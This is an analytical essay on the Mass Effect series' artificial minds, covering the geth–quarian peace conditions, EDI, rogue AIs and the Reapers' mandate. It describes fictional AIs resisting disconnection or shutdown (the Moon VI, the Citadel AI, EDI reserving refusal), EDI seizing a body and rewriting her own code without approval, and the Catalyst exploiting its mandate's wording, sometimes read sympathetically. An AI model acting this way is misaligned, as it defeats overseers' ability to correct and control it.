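In *Mass Effect 3*, Shepard again has to decide the fate of geth, this time all of them, and the quarians' survival depends on the same decision. In 2186 the quarian admirals begin open war against the geth. Admiral Han'Gerrel, who leads the attack, has fitted guns to the liveships that grow the fleet's food, so nearly every living quarian is in the battle.

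Shamus (2016), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 43*, points out that the quarians chose a very bad time to try to retake Rannoch. The Reapers have already invaded the galaxy. A fleet might hide from them for a while, but 17 million people settled on one planet would be among the first to die. He still finds Gerrel believable, because the quarians have wanted Rannoch back for centuries and foolish leaders are common in real life.

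The quarian attack at first drives the geth back to Rannoch and destroys the structure they were building to hold all their programs, many of which were already inside. Each loss also leaves the surviving geth less intelligent, and Legion asks Shepard to imagine the same happening with every human death on Earth. "Self-preservation took precedence," it says, and the geth let the Reapers control them in return for upgrades that make them more intelligent and better at fighting. Most geth had turned down Sovereign's offer a few years earlier, when nobody was attacking them. As in the Morning War, a quarian attack makes the geth more dangerous.

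### From the dreadnought to Rannoch

The admirals ask Shepard to disable a geth dreadnought, a very large warship that is broadcasting the Reapers' signal. Shepard finds Legion restrained aboard, where the other geth are using it against its will to transmit the signal. Once Shepard frees Legion, the dreadnought is defenceless. Gerrel had agreed to use this opening to rescue the liveships, but he fires on the dreadnought instead, with Shepard still inside.

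Shepard can then take on two optional missions. In one, Shepard enters the geth server that holds the recordings of the Morning War. In the other, Shepard searches for Admiral Zaal'Koris, who argued against the current war, obeyed the vote when he lost, and has crashed on Rannoch. Koris asks Shepard to save his crew instead of him. A persuasive Shepard can convince him to accept rescue and let the crew die, because he might be able to restrain the other admirals.

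The last source of the signal is a base on Rannoch that turns out to contain a Reaper. Shepard marks it with a targeting laser and the quarian fleet kills it from orbit. "Finish your war," it can tell Shepard as it dies. "We will be waiting." Its death frees the geth from Reaper control, but they lose their upgrades, and Gerrel presses the attack.

### The decision under fire

Legion still carries the Reaper code. It proposes uploading the code to all the geth, who would keep the extra intelligence without anyone controlling them. Tali begs Shepard to refuse, because upgraded geth could destroy the quarian fleet firing on them. Shepard allows or forbids the upload. Whichever of the two is overruled protests, and Shepard has to choose again.

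If Shepard lets the upload finish while the quarians are still attacking, the geth wipe them out. Tali then throws herself off a cliff, and according to Gamer Guides, neither her loyalty nor a romance with Shepard changes this. If Shepard forbids the upload, Legion attacks, Shepard kills it, and the quarian fleet destroys all the geth. If Shepard persuades the quarians to stop firing while Legion finishes the upload, both fleets join the war against the Reapers.

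Shamus (2016), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 44*, has always sided with the geth when he could not get peace. He argues that the quarians have been the aggressors for centuries, and that liking Tali does not justify exterminating a species. His first claim is too broad, because the liveships carry children and quarians who agreed with Koris, none of whom chose the war. A better argument for the same decision is that the upload only gives the geth the means to defend themselves, so Gerrel could still save his people by ceasing fire. Without the upload, the geth have no way to survive. But if Shepard can see that Gerrel will not stop, this difference matters little, because either choice ends in an extinction.

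### How the game decides whether peace is possible

The option to make peace appears only if the player has met several conditions, most of which the game never mentions. Some are compulsory. Tali and Legion must both have survived the second game, and Shepard must have completed the mission in the geth server, so every player who makes peace has seen the geth's record of how the first war began. According to Game Rant, Shepard must also have completed Legion's mission against the heretics. Shepard needs a high reputation too, but the guides give different thresholds: four bars in the Mass Effect Wiki, 75% in Game Rant and 80% in Fextralife's *Romance Guide*.

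The player must also have earned at least five points from a hidden list. The wiki's point values come from the official Prima Games guide, and Game Rant lists the same values.

| Earlier act | Game | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying the heretics instead of rewriting them | Second | 2 |
| Saving Tali from exile without exposing her father's experiments on geth | Second | 2 |
| Settling a quarrel between Tali and Legion without taking sides | Second | 1 |
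| Completing the search for Koris | Third | 1 |
| Saving Koris himself | Third | 1 |

Peace between the quarians and geth requires at least five of seven possible points. Only two of those points come from the third game, so Shepard has to bring at least three from the second, and players who start with the third game cannot make peace.

Shepard can still make peace after rewriting the heretics, which earns no points. At Tali's trial, Shepard earns two points by persuading the admirals to acquit her while keeping the evidence against her father secret. TheGamer notes that a player without the persuasion score can do this by rallying the crowd, but only after helping certain quarians earlier in the game. When Tali later catches Legion preparing to report on the quarian fleet, getting both to back down earns one point. In the third game, looking for Koris and saving him earns two more. These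 total five points, just enough for the peace option to appear if Shepard has also met the compulsory conditions.

A player on EA Forums, the publisher's discussion site, asked why they could not make peace. Another user suggested that the player had rewritten the heretics and failed to settle the quarrel between Tali and Legion, which would leave four points, two for the trial and two for Koris. The player then blamed the decision to rewrite the heretics, but settling the quarrel would also have been enough. Winning back Tali's or Legion's loyalty afterwards does not recover the point.

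These two playthroughs differ in one conversation, about a year before the battle. That conversation is hard to get right. According to TheGamer, the game checks what proportion of the available Paragon or Renegade points a player has earned so far, so players with a nearly full bar can still fail.

A larger share of players made peace in the 2021 *Legendary Edition* than in the original game. BioWare's 2013 figures, reported by Kotaku Australia, show that 37% of players who finished the game sided with the geth and 27% with the quarians, which leaves about 36% for peace. For the *Legendary Edition*, AIPT (2021) reports 80% for peace, 11% for the geth and 9% for the quarians. The remaster contains all three games, so its players were more likely to have a suitable save from the second, and by then they could look up the conditions. Kotaku Australia notes that the new figures do not separate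 first-time players from people who had finished the trilogy many times. The 2013 figure is probably a better guide to how often people made peace without help.

### Trust, and someone both sides will listen to

The wiki describes the points as a measure of how much the two peoples trust Shepard. That fits most of the list. The trial makes quarians willing to listen to Shepard, and Koris speaks up for the ceasefire if he is alive. According to TheGamer, settling the quarrel leads Tali to oppose the war.

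Destroying the heretics does not fit so well, since killing geth is unlikely to earn their trust. The wiki gives two other reasons why it helps. Legion says that without the heretics, the geth found it harder to reach a consensus to join the Reapers. The geth fleet is also weaker, so fewer quarians die before the ceasefire. Peace on Rannoch therefore depends partly on the balance of forces and the number of dead, as real ceasefires often do. Rewriting the heretics, which the second game labels the Paragon choice, makes peace harder to reach because Shepard then has to earn every other point on the list.

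All the persuasion is aimed at the quarians. Legion only needs them to stop shooting, for about two minutes according to *Great Moments in Gaming*, Goomba Stomp's essay on the scene. But in that time the quarians would give up their advantage while the geth became much stronger, and the geth cannot prove beforehand that they will not use that strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which two sides can both prefer peace and still fight because neither can bind itself to keep a promise later. The quarians have some reason to be afraid, since the upgraded geth do destroy the fleet if it keeps firing.

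Tali tries to call off the attack first and fails, even though she may be an admiral herself. Shepard succeeds, though neither of them can guarantee what the geth will do. But Shepard has a record of dealing fairly with both peoples, and a reason to want both alive, since Shepard needs their ships to fight the Reapers. The quarians and the geth do not reach peace without this outsider in any version of the story. Rannoch is good evidence that a war between makers and machines can end in a settlement, but it gives little reason to expect the two sides to reach one by themselves.

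### The Reaper code and Legion's death

The Reaper code gives the geth what the wiki calls "true intelligence". According to Goomba Stomp, it makes each geth an individual and effectively ends the collective.

Legion finds that sending the code is not enough. It has to break up its own 1,183 programs and spread them among the other geth, and this kills it. In his account of the mission, Shamus calls the death "lazy pathos" because Legion is only sending data, and computers routinely copy data without losing the original. He is right by the series' own rules, since the geth relied on copies in the Morning War and nobody explains why Legion cannot do the same. In the player essay *By the Homeworld I Hope to See One Day*, RhymesMcFist describes sobbing over the loss of Legion but also complains that the sacrifice comes "almost without explanation".

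Before the upload, Legion asks Tali whether she remembers the question that frightened her ancestors: "Does this unit have a soul?" If Shepard makes peace, Tali answers yes just before Legion dies, and it replies, "I know, Tali. But thank you." Legion normally calls itself "we", and RhymesMcFist interprets the change to "I" as the writers giving Legion a soul that players already knew it had.

The scene can also be taken to mean that the geth become persons only once they are individuals, as humans are. Goomba Stomp accepts this reading and describes a soul as "what makes us individuals". But if individuality is required, the geth that asked in the nineteenth century whether it had a soul was not a person, because it could hardly think outside a network. The quarians who tried to destroy it would then have done much less wrong than the rest of the trilogy implies.

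Making the geth more like humans also goes against what Chris L'Etoile, who wrote Legion in the second game, wanted. In comments reposted by ResetEra forum user Fiery Phoenix, L'Etoile said he had tried to avoid another Data, the *Star Trek* android who longs to be human. He thought the geth were comfortable as they were, had no reason to want to be organic, and should be strong enough "to want to better themselves, not change themselves". It seems unlikely that he would have ended Legion's story with the word "I", though he left BioWare shortly before the second game came out and was discussing that game, not the events on Rannoch.

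L'Etoile recalled that while he was writing the geth, someone senior wanted Legion to be obsessed with Shepard. He thought this made no sense for a being without emotions, so he played it down as much as he could. A more human Legion was therefore already partly present in the second game, and the third game's writers did not invent it.

The geth also have a practical reason to want the code, unrelated to envy of humans. The quarian attack had just shown them the danger of relying on many programs working together to think. Programs that can think alone would be much harder to cripple. L'Etoile might have counted that as bettering themselves. It is harder to explain why the geth would take this improvement from the Reapers when they had once refused a shortcut because they wanted to build their own future. The code is still the Reapers' work, even with no Reaper left on Rannoch to control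 it.

After the peace, the upgraded geth still don't live like humans, and some of what they do is about as strange as anything in Mass Effect 2. Tali reports that they are building settlements for the returning quarians, far more efficiently than the quarians could. Some quarians have also volunteered to run geth programs in their environment suits. The programs imitate mild infections to gradually strengthen quarian immune systems, which are too weak for life outside a suit.

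Tali's answer about the soul does not depend on the upload. According to TV Tropes, she also tells Legion that it has a soul in the version where she helps to kill it and the other geth never become individuals. Legion already carries the Reaper code by then, so she might not have said the same to an ordinary geth. Some of her ancestors, though, had defended the first geth as living beings.

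## Other artificial minds in the series

Mass Effect has several created minds besides the geth. Some turn on the people around them and others do not. EDI, the AI aboard Shepard's ship, the *Normandy*, and the human crew learn to trust each other by working together, while the quarians and geth on Rannoch need an outsider to bring them to peace. The cases can be compared by who made each mind, how its makers limited it, who attacked first and how it ended. Shepard meets some of these minds in person but only hears about others, sometimes from characters with a stake in how the story is told.

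### EDI's origins

Cerberus built EDI (Enhanced Defense Intelligence) partly from two machines that had killed people, and used her to protect the *Normandy* from electronic attack.

In an optional mission in the first game, Shepard shuts down an Alliance military training VI that has taken over the drones and gun turrets at a base on Earth's Moon. According to TV Tropes, the VI killed staff when they tried to disconnect it, and there are hints that someone had modified it into a true AI. As Shepard destroys the last of its hardware, binary digits that spell "HELP" run across the screen. In *About EDI*, a post on the publisher's forum, Cleaver2012 points out that players learn only in the third game, at Cerberus's headquarters, that this program became EDI.

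Giant Bomb reports that certain dialogue choices reveal that Cerberus also built EDI from some of the remains of Sovereign, a dead Reaper. EDI is not the greatest danger on the ship despite this origin, so a mind's origin does not determine how it will behave.

One contributor to TV Tropes argues that the Moon program acted in self-defence, as the geth did. The attempt to disconnect the program and its call for help both support this. But Shepard arrives after the deaths, so the player cannot tell whether the program seized the drones before or after anyone threatened it.

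### What EDI does without her shackles

Cerberus limited EDI with what the crew call shackles. Giant Bomb suggests that the deaths on the Moon may have been the reason. At first she can use only the ship's weapons and communications, and other blocks keep her from telling the crew much of what she knows about Cerberus. The pilot, Jeff "Joker" Moreau, distrusts her despite these restrictions.

Joker removes EDI's shackles when the Collectors board the *Normandy* while Shepard is away and abduct the rest of the crew. He gives her full access to the ship because he has no other way to escape, and he has no time to find out what she will do with it. The player controls Joker in this scene, and so is the one who frees her.

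EDI saves the ship and keeps her access to its systems. Gamicus describes her as "usually content to advise" the people who fly and maintain it. Miranda Lawson, who leads the Cerberus team aboard, is unhappy that EDI keeps this access. According to the Heroes Wiki, a fan-run site about fictional heroes, EDI answers that the crew are her friends and that she would not betray them. A treacherous AI would give the same answer, so her later behaviour is better evidence. She never turns the systems against the crew, although she could and everyone aboard depends on them.

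EDI turns against Cerberus. Once the blocks on her are gone, she can tell Shepard in *Mass Effect 2* that the group has about 150 agents and an income of several billion credits a year. She also explains how it copied the Alliance's most advanced warship to build the new *Normandy*. After Shepard breaks with Cerberus, the group tries to take the ship back by remote signal, but EDI blocks the signal and floods Cerberus's data storage with junk.

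EDI has therefore rebelled against her makers. Javik, a Prothean soldier whom Shepard can revive in the third game after 50,000 years in stasis, accuses her of this. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, when she tells him that she has gone beyond her original programming, he answers that she chose to turn on her creators, and he finds her freedom to choose very troubling. But several humans on the ship also worked for Cerberus and left it, and Javik is suspicious of at least one of them too. If both humans and an AI abandon a terrorist group, the most likely reason is what the group is like, so rebelling against one's makers is a poor measure of how dangerous a mind is to organic life in general.

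EDI's most alarming act is taking a second body. *Mass Effect Retrospective 39* (Shamus, 2016) describes how she is scanning the disabled body of Eva Coré, a Cerberus robot that posed as a human scientist, when it wakes and fights her. EDI wins and takes over the body without the crew's prior approval. She uses it to join Shepard's missions and, with Shepard's encouragement, to begin a romance with Joker. Coré, which had obeyed Cerberus throughout and nearly killed one of Shepard's companions on its leader's orders, did the crew far more harm than the unshackled EDI.

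### EDI changes her own priorities

In the third game, EDI often asks Shepard about human behaviour. Late in the war, she says she will change the part of her program that protects her own existence. She finds the Reapers repulsive because they care only about preserving themselves. She says that Joker risked his life to free her from servitude, that she would risk ceasing to function for him, and that her core programming should reflect that.

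The Moon program fought when people tried to disconnect it, and the obvious motive is a wish to survive. EDI weakens that motive in herself and becomes willing to die for someone she cares about. But she does not agree to let anyone switch her off, and she could still resist an order to shut down.

The fan-made collection *Transcriptions of in-game Mass Effect Trilogy Conversations* (2020) calls this exchange "very crucial" because EDI can rewrite her own core code, which its compiler thinks the Reapers and the Catalyst cannot do. This ability is also a reason for caution, since an AI that can lower its concern for itself could presumably lower its concern for the crew. Cerberus knew what EDI's old shackles were because it set them, but Shepard has only EDI's word for what she has changed. Still, EDI tells Shepard about the change and explains her reasons, and the change puts her at more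 risk than anyone else. She has given the crew good evidence about her character, on which their safety now depends.

### The AI hidden on the Citadel

In the first game, Shepard finds that someone has rigged a gambling machine in a Citadel casino to send money to a private account. The trail leads to a hidden AI, which says it grew out of a thief's scheme to rob the casino. The AI tells Shepard that organics must destroy or control all synthetic life.

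When Shepard moves to disable the AI, it tries to blow itself up while Shepard is beside it. Fextralife's *Citadel*, a guide to the quest, lists two ways to stop it. Shepard can shoot a power junction, or enter a code to disarm it and collect some of the stolen money, with a larger reward for working faster. Neither spares the AI, so the player confirms its view of organics either way.

The AI's fear is reasonable. It is unlicensed, and Citadel officers once shot the station's last known AIs while an appeal was pending. It therefore has good reason to hide, but organics who find a hidden AI stealing money can reasonably think it dangerous. The quarians, as organics judging synthetics, made a similar mistake about the geth. Still, the AI is the first to use lethal force in this encounter, and it gives Shepard no chance to offer better terms.

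### The human mind in Overlord

*Overlord*, an expansion to the second game, at first seems to be another story about a rogue machine. A Cerberus station on the planet Aite stops responding. Its chief scientist, Gavin Archer, survives and tells Shepard that a VI has taken control of the station's captive geth and is trying to transmit itself off the planet. Shepard fights the geth and destroys the antenna.

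Archer then admits that his team connected the mind of his brother David to a VI in order to influence the geth. According to Archer, the VI overpowered David's mind and became something like a virus. The Mass Effect Wiki reproduces the logs that Archer left around the station. In one, he tells staff worried about handling live geth, "Someday your sons and daughters will thank you." In the last, he calls for help and discovers that something has jammed the signal.

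At the end, Shepard finds David wired into the machinery and learns that Archer forced him into the experiment. The harsh electronic noise Shepard has heard throughout the station is David's voice, begging for quiet. The supposed machine uprising was largely the reaction of a tortured man who had suddenly gained control of an army. Archer, who explains the events to Shepard for most of the story, was the first to attack.

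Shepard can take David to Grissom Academy, a school, or leave him with Archer. Fextralife's *Overlord* gives Shepard's reason for leaving him: the research may prevent a war with the geth. If Shepard rescues David, he is much better in the third game. TV Tropes' *Heartwarming moments from Mass Effect 3* records that he recognizes EDI and apologizes to her, and she tells him that "No apology is necessary". If Shepard leaves David with Archer and later makes peace on Rannoch through persuasion, rather than by controlling the geth as Archer had wanted to, Archer kills himself because David has suffered for nothing, according to the Villains Wiki.

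### The machine wars that Javik reports

The worst machine wars in the series happened before any of its living characters were born, except perhaps Javik. In 2012 he was available only in a paid expansion or the special editions of Mass Effect 3, so many players finished the trilogy without hearing about these wars.

Javik tells Shepard in *Mass Effect 3* that the Protheans faced the danger of machine intelligence very early. "They rebelled against us," he says of the machines. The Protheans decided that they could win only by uniting all organic life in their empire. They were beginning to win what he calls the Metacon War when the Reapers arrived.

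Javik's account of the Protheans' conflict with machines leaves out most of what is needed to judge it. He says that his people "encountered" machine intelligence, which suggests that it was new to them, but also that it rebelled, which suggests that it had served them. He never explains who built the machines or what happened before the fighting. He does say that the Protheans could not allow machines to surpass them, so they may well have struck first.

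Javik did not see the war begin either. He was born generations into the later war against the Reapers, and he knows even that war's early years only in fragments, from memory shards, devices that soldiers handed down. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, nobody can easily corroborate what he says about his people. The story was also useful to the empire because it excused the conquest of every other species. Javik says that those that did not want to become Prothean "weren't given a choice."

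Javik's other example is the zha'til. The zha, whose homeworld was dying, joined themselves to AIs to survive. When the Reapers came, they took control of the AIs and turned the zha'til into hostile swarms. The Protheans destroyed them by making their star explode. Javik tells this story as proof that synthetics are always treacherous, to persuade Shepard to throw a geth out of the airlock. But the AIs turned hostile because the Reapers took them over, and the Reapers do the same to organic minds. They indoctrinated Javik's own crew, who turned on him, and he killed them.

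Javik also says that the Protheans bred the rachni, an insect-like organic species, as weapons, and that the rachni turned on their masters. If he is right, organic creatures bred for obedience and war can rebel just as synthetic ones can.

Victory, the Prothean VI in charge of Javik's bunker, stays loyal, but it kills Protheans by following their own priorities. In the memories Javik shows Shepard of the day the Reapers found the bunker, Victory floods it with neutron radiation to clear out the attackers, although Javik protests that some pods still work and the soldiers in them are alive. It then warns that it will ration power among the few hundred people left, and Javik begs it not to shut off more pods. Victory saves Javik, but no one else ever wakes. It justifies the soldiers' deaths with the words Javik had used when he abandoned refugees outside: "Their sacrifice will be honored in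 the coming empire."

### Seen and reported

The Mass Effect Wiki lists Tallaris, a rogue AI that the asari stopped by destroying one of their own colonies. In the novel *Mass Effect Andromeda: Initiation*, thieves steal an AI's core code. One copy, merged with a station's VI and contaminated with data from a weapons experiment, becomes a killer called Medea. The same code is the basis of SAM, the AI that helps the human heroes of *Andromeda*. Medea and SAM behave very differently despite their common origin, as do the geth and the heretics.

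| Mind | Maker | Limits | First attack | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon VI | Alliance | Meant only for training | Unclear; staff tried to disconnect it | Shepard shuts it down; Cerberus reuses it | Fight seen, earlier deaths reported |
| EDI | Cerberus | Shackles, until Joker removes them | None against the crew | Stays loyal to the crew | Seen |
| Citadel AI | A thief | None; hides from the law | The AI, facing shutdown | Shepard destroys it | Seen; origin reported |
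| David and the VI | Archer's team | Forced connection to machinery | Archer | Shepard rescues David or leaves him | Seen, after a misleading report |
| Metacon machines | Unknown | Unknown | The machines, according to Javik | The Reapers interrupt the war | Reported |
| Zha'til | The zha | Unknown | The Reapers, who seize control | The Protheans destroy them | Reported |
| Geth | Quarians | Capped intelligence, ownership | Quarians | Truce or one side's extinction | Outbreak recorded, ending seen |
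| Heretics | Quarians, as part of the geth | None after the split | Heretics | Shepard rewrites or destroys them | Seen |

The player sees EDI stay loyal and can see the truce on Rannoch, but learns of the Metacon War and the destruction of the zha'til only from Javik. The events the player sees deserve more weight than Javik's accounts, especially after *Overlord*, in which the man who reports a machine uprising turns out to have caused it. The player also sees hostile machines in the heretics and the Citadel AI, but on a far smaller scale than the wars Javik describes.

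However, the player sees only a short period. EDI has been free for about a year when the Reaper war ends, and the truce on Rannoch is more recent. Javik says that no such peace can last, and a few months of peace can't show whether he is wrong about the next few centuries. His reports cover whole civilizations over long periods, though he knows little about how their wars began.

Shepard's job also skews which AIs the player meets. The Alliance sends Shepard to the Moon, and Cerberus sends Shepard to Aite, because something has already gone wrong there. Nobody would have a reason to send Shepard to an AI that had worked for decades without trouble.

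## Why the Reapers harvest civilizations

The Reapers have killed far more people than all the other machines in the series combined, yet they claim to be helping the people they kill. They start preparing for each harvest long before its victims exist.

### How a harvest works

The Reapers built the mass relays and the Citadel so that any species that reached the stars would find them and base its technology on them. GameBanshee's *Ilos*, a guide to a late mission in the first game, explains that the Citadel is an enormous relay. The Reapers expected every civilization to make the station its centre, so they designed it as a trap. They hibernate in dark space, the mostly starless region between galaxies, where nobody will find them by accident while they are vulnerable, and return through the Citadel.

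People could have noticed that the Protheans did not build the relays. The *Mass Effect 2 Arrival DLC Transcript*, a fan transcript of an expansion, includes in-game news reports about Amanda Kenson, a scientist who dated relays by the dust that had collected around them. She found that most were far older than the Protheans. The asari had tried a similar method centuries earlier and discounted it.

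The trap also needs the keepers, docile creatures that maintain the Citadel. In another fan transcript, *Mass Effect 1/2*, a salarian who has studied them reports that Sovereign's makers engineered them millions of years ago. Their genes record a reaction to a signal about every 50,000 years, much as tree rings record droughts. One Reaper, Sovereign in the current cycle, acts as a vanguard. When it decides the time has come, it signals the Citadel, which signals the keepers to open the relay to the rest of the fleet.

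The Reapers then attack the centre of government first. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, they destroyed the Prothean leadership at once and disrupted the relay network, leaving each Prothean system to fight alone. They used the Citadel's records to hunt down the survivors. Even so, the killing took decades according to Lords of Gaming's *The Vigil Conversation Is the Signature Moment of the Mass Effect Trilogy* (2021), or centuries according to Giant Bomb. The longer figure fits better with Javik, who was born generations into the war.

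The Reapers turn some harvested people into husks, mindless cyborgs that they use as soldiers, and process others into material for a new Reaper. In the second game, Shepard finds an unfinished Reaper at the Collectors' base, with a skull, arms and ribcage like a human's. EDI concludes that it has already consumed tens of thousands of people, and she suspects that this is how Reapers reproduce. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the core of each Reaper resembles the species that went into it, while the outer hull follows a standard design.

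The Reapers leave less advanced species alive, as they did with Stone Age humans 50,000 years ago. They do not spare artificial minds in this way. They will use machines as allies, and use viruses on those that refuse, but according to the wiki they would eventually harvest these machines too. The heretic geth were therefore probably helping to cause their own destruction.

In the current cycle, the keepers ignore Sovereign because a few Prothean scientists, who survived the last harvest in stasis, altered the Citadel's signal. Sovereign has to use Saren and the heretics to attack the station instead. After Sovereign's death, the other Reapers head for a relay at the edge of the galaxy that would give them access to the whole network. Shepard or Alliance forces destroy this relay with an asteroid, which kills about 300,000 batarian colonists and delays the invasion by about six months. When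 the Reapers arrive, the Council still holds the Citadel and its members can still travel. Otherwise, Shepard could hardly build the alliance in the third game.

### Indoctrination

Indoctrination lets the Reapers take a civilization partly from within. Anyone who spends too long near a Reaper or certain Reaper devices gradually comes to believe that the Reapers are right and will do anything to serve them. The Reapers can control how quickly this happens. A mind they take over completely is of little use for difficult work, so they leave useful people enough free will to stay competent. Ideally for the Reapers, these people think they are still acting on their own convictions.

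Kenson's team shows how indoctrination happens. They find a Reaper device that gives them a vision of the coming invasion, and they plan to destroy the relay to prevent it. Their logs then record nightmares about an enormous ship and whispers nobody can quite make out. Kenson feels dread as the work nears completion. Later she argues that nobody knows what the Reapers want and that life has continued after their earlier visits. She finally sedates Shepard for two days so that the Reapers can arrive on time.

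Kenson's argument has some basis, because life did continue after each harvest. The Catalyst makes much the same point in defending the sparing of younger species. Kenson appears to reach her new position by reasoning, which makes it hard for her or anyone else to notice that something is steering her.

Indoctrination does not require a living Reaper. In *Mass Effect 2*, a Cerberus team of nearly a hundred boards a wrecked Reaper that has been adrift for 37 million years. Two of the researchers discover that they both remember the same woman as their wife, down to the stockings she wore one day. Their leader stares at samples for hours and says he is "listening" to them. By the time Shepard arrives, the ship is full of husks.

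The Reapers also use indoctrination in politics. During the invasion of Earth, they invite human leaders aboard for peace talks in order to indoctrinate them and pacify the population. Harbinger, the first Reaper, has already told Shepard, "Your leaders will beg to serve us." Any agreement the Reapers obtained this way would be worthless as consent, and praise for the harvest from people who have spent time near Reapers is poor evidence that it does any good. Some fans later suspected that Shepard was indoctrinated too.

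### What the Reapers say about their motive

In the first game, Sovereign refuses to explain the harvest. It claims that the Reapers have neither beginning nor end and that Shepard could not understand them. The Protheans never learned the motive either. Drew Karpyshyn, the lead writer, has said that the team modelled the Reapers on the elder gods of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and such beings are more frightening if nobody knows what they want.

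After Shepard destroys the unfinished human Reaper, Harbinger calls the Reapers humanity's "salvation through destruction", but it never says what humans need saving from. In the third game, the Reaper on Rannoch contrasts the order its kind represents with the chaos of organic life and tells Shepard, "Without our intervention, organics are doomed."

The Catalyst finally identifies the danger as the machines that organic civilizations build. It describes the harvest as preservation, saying that the Reapers store each advanced civilization in Reaper form before its own machines can destroy it, and that this makes room for younger life.

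Most of these statements are compatible. Sovereign may have seen no point in explaining itself to someone it expected to kill. But the explanation also changed because BioWare had only vague plans for the ending while it was making the first two games. The writers had probably not yet chosen the Reapers' motive when they wrote Sovereign's speech, so players who return to the speech after finishing the trilogy are reading a later explanation into it.

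### The Leviathans and their machine

The *Leviathan* expansion explains where the Catalyst came from. Shepard finds one of the last Leviathans, a species of enormous aquatic creatures, at the bottom of an alien ocean. It talks by taking hold of Shepard's mind. *Mass Effect 3 (Leviathan DLC)*, a fan transcript, records the conversation.

The Leviathans once ruled the galaxy by controlling the minds of other species, who served them and paid them tribute. These species kept building machines that destroyed them, and as one Leviathan tells Shepard, "Tribute does not flow from a dead race." The Leviathans therefore built an intelligence with a mandate "to preserve life at any cost". When Shepard asks why they built another machine after seeing what had happened to the other species, the Leviathan answers that they thought of the intelligence as "simply another tool". The quarians had thought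 of the geth in much the same way, but they had not seen earlier machines destroy their makers.

The intelligence studied how civilizations develop and created an army of servants to collect physical data from organic life across the galaxy. These servants attacked the Leviathans without warning. The intelligence built Harbinger from the bodies of its makers, and later Reapers copied Harbinger's form. The Reapers also inherited a power to influence organic minds, which they refined over many cycles into indoctrination. A few Leviathans escaped and had the species they controlled erase the evidence that Leviathans had existed. This happened at least a billion years ago, judging by the age of one Reaper corpse.

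The Leviathan adds a motive that Sovereign and Harbinger never mention. It says the intelligence does not consider its task complete and will continue the harvests until it finds what it is looking for. "The galaxy itself became an experiment," the Leviathan says. The intelligence had the Reapers build the relays to shorten the time between cycles. On this account, the harvests, which have gone on for a billion years, are a temporary measure that also supplies data for a better solution.

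The Leviathan's story deserves some of the same doubt as Javik's. The speaker is descended from survivors of the losing side, and nobody else alive except the Reapers witnessed the events it describes. It has no obvious reason to invent its people's defeat, but it might well be flattering them when it says their subjects were "cared for".

### How the mandate allows the harvest

The intelligence came to believe that advanced civilizations will always build machines that destroy them. If that were true, the wording of its mandate would allow the harvest.

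1. The mandate protects "life" in general. It mentions no particular person or species, so the intelligence may sacrifice some lives to keep life as a whole going.
2. The mandate does not say what counts as preserving. If storage counts, the intelligence can kill everyone in a civilization and still claim to have preserved it.
3. "At any cost" removes the limits on how the intelligence does this. Suffering and the lack of consent are costs, and the Leviathans had agreed in advance to any cost.
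4. The mandate makes no exception for the Leviathans. They were an advanced civilization like the others, and probably the one best able to stop the plan.
5. Nothing in the mandate tells the intelligence when to stop.

These steps show that the intelligence's instructions allow the harvest, but not that they require it. The same instructions would have allowed it to protect people while they were alive. It had enough control over technology to lead every civilization in the galaxy to the same relays, so it could presumably have led some of them away from building dangerous machines. "At any cost" does favour harsher methods, because a dead civilization can never build anything again.

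The mandate also leaves out the Leviathans' need for living subjects who could provide tribute, which a species stored inside a Reaper cannot do. The intelligence may have followed its instructions exactly and still defeated their purpose, a kind of failure that also worries people who build real AI systems.

The exact instructions are uncertain. The wiki describes the original task differently, as stopping organics and synthetics from killing each other. The Reapers could do that by destroying both sides, without storing anyone. Instead, they turn their victims into new Reapers, which fits the Leviathan's wording better.

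### What the harvest preserves

"Preserving life" can mean keeping people alive, letting a civilization's history continue, or storing a record of that civilization. The Catalyst's defence of the harvest depends on treating a stored record as enough.

| What is preserved | What this requires | What the harvest does |
|---|---|---|
| Living persons | Individuals go on having experiences and making choices | Ends this, unless people survive inside a Reaper |
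| A civilization's continuing history | New generations inherit its culture and change it | Ends this |
| A stored record | Genetic material, memories or knowledge survive somewhere | Keeps some of this |

The best argument that harvested people survive is a description, quoted by the wiki, of the Reapers as "billions of organic minds, uploaded and conjoined within immortal machine bodies." If a copied mind is still the same person, the colonists whom the Collectors dissolved might be alive in some sense. But the minds are joined, and no Reaper in the trilogy speaks as one of the people inside it. Geth programs might accept such an existence, since they already think by linking together. A human would lose any separate life without being asked.

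A civilization can survive terrible losses. The quarians who escaped from Rannoch raised children, argued about what had gone wrong and changed their laws, but a harvested civilization does none of this. A Reaper probably does not carry on the civilization it was made from, even if it is a kind of nation that thinks and acts for millions of years. Harbinger was made from the Leviathans, yet it and the other Reapers hunt the surviving Leviathans as enemies.

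The harvest preserves records of civilizations, but poorly. The Collectors are descended from the Protheans but retain none of their culture, and husks preserve even less. Later civilizations cannot consult what the Reapers store. People in Shepard's time know about the Protheans from ruins and from messages the Protheans left behind.

Even a good record of a person is a poor substitute for that person. Vigil, the Prothean program that explains the Citadel trap to Shepard, uses personality imprints from Ksad Ishan, who ran the research station on Ilos. Vigil can pass on what the Protheans discovered, but it doesn't bring Ishan back. The quarians understood that the recordings of their own ancestors had the same limit.

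The Catalyst's argument is stronger for the species it spares. Humans exist partly because the Reapers left them alone, and if machines would otherwise have wiped out all organic life, the harvest saved humanity. That would be a reason to sacrifice the Protheans for the sake of other species, but it would not mean that the harvest preserved the Protheans themselves.

### Whether the Leviathans made a mistake

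Shepard tells the Leviathan that everyone is now suffering for its people's mistake. The Leviathan replies, "There was no mistake. It still serves its purpose." The answer is strange because the intelligence killed most of the Leviathan's species, and the Leviathan has just accused it of betrayal and will soon admit that its purpose "has not been fulfilled". The Leviathan may mean only that the intelligence is still working on its assigned task. Pride is another likely explanation, since the Leviathans considered themselves above the concerns of other species and would find it hard to admit an error to a human.

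The answer also makes sense if the Leviathan cares little whether other species are harvested. At first it intends to keep Shepard as a servant and let the Reapers take the rest of the galaxy. It agrees to fight only after Shepard points out that the Reapers now know where it lives, and it says it will fight for its own kind and enslave the Reapers.

Players who have completed *Leviathan* can hear the Catalyst say at the end of the game that its makers did not understand that they were part of the problem they had asked it to solve. This criticism has some merit. The Leviathans ruled the galaxy while their subjects repeatedly built dangerous machines, and they responded by building a more powerful one and expecting it to obey. But that doesn't mean they deserved to die. The Catalyst could have told them what it had found, but by the Leviathan's account it gave "no reason" before the slaughter.

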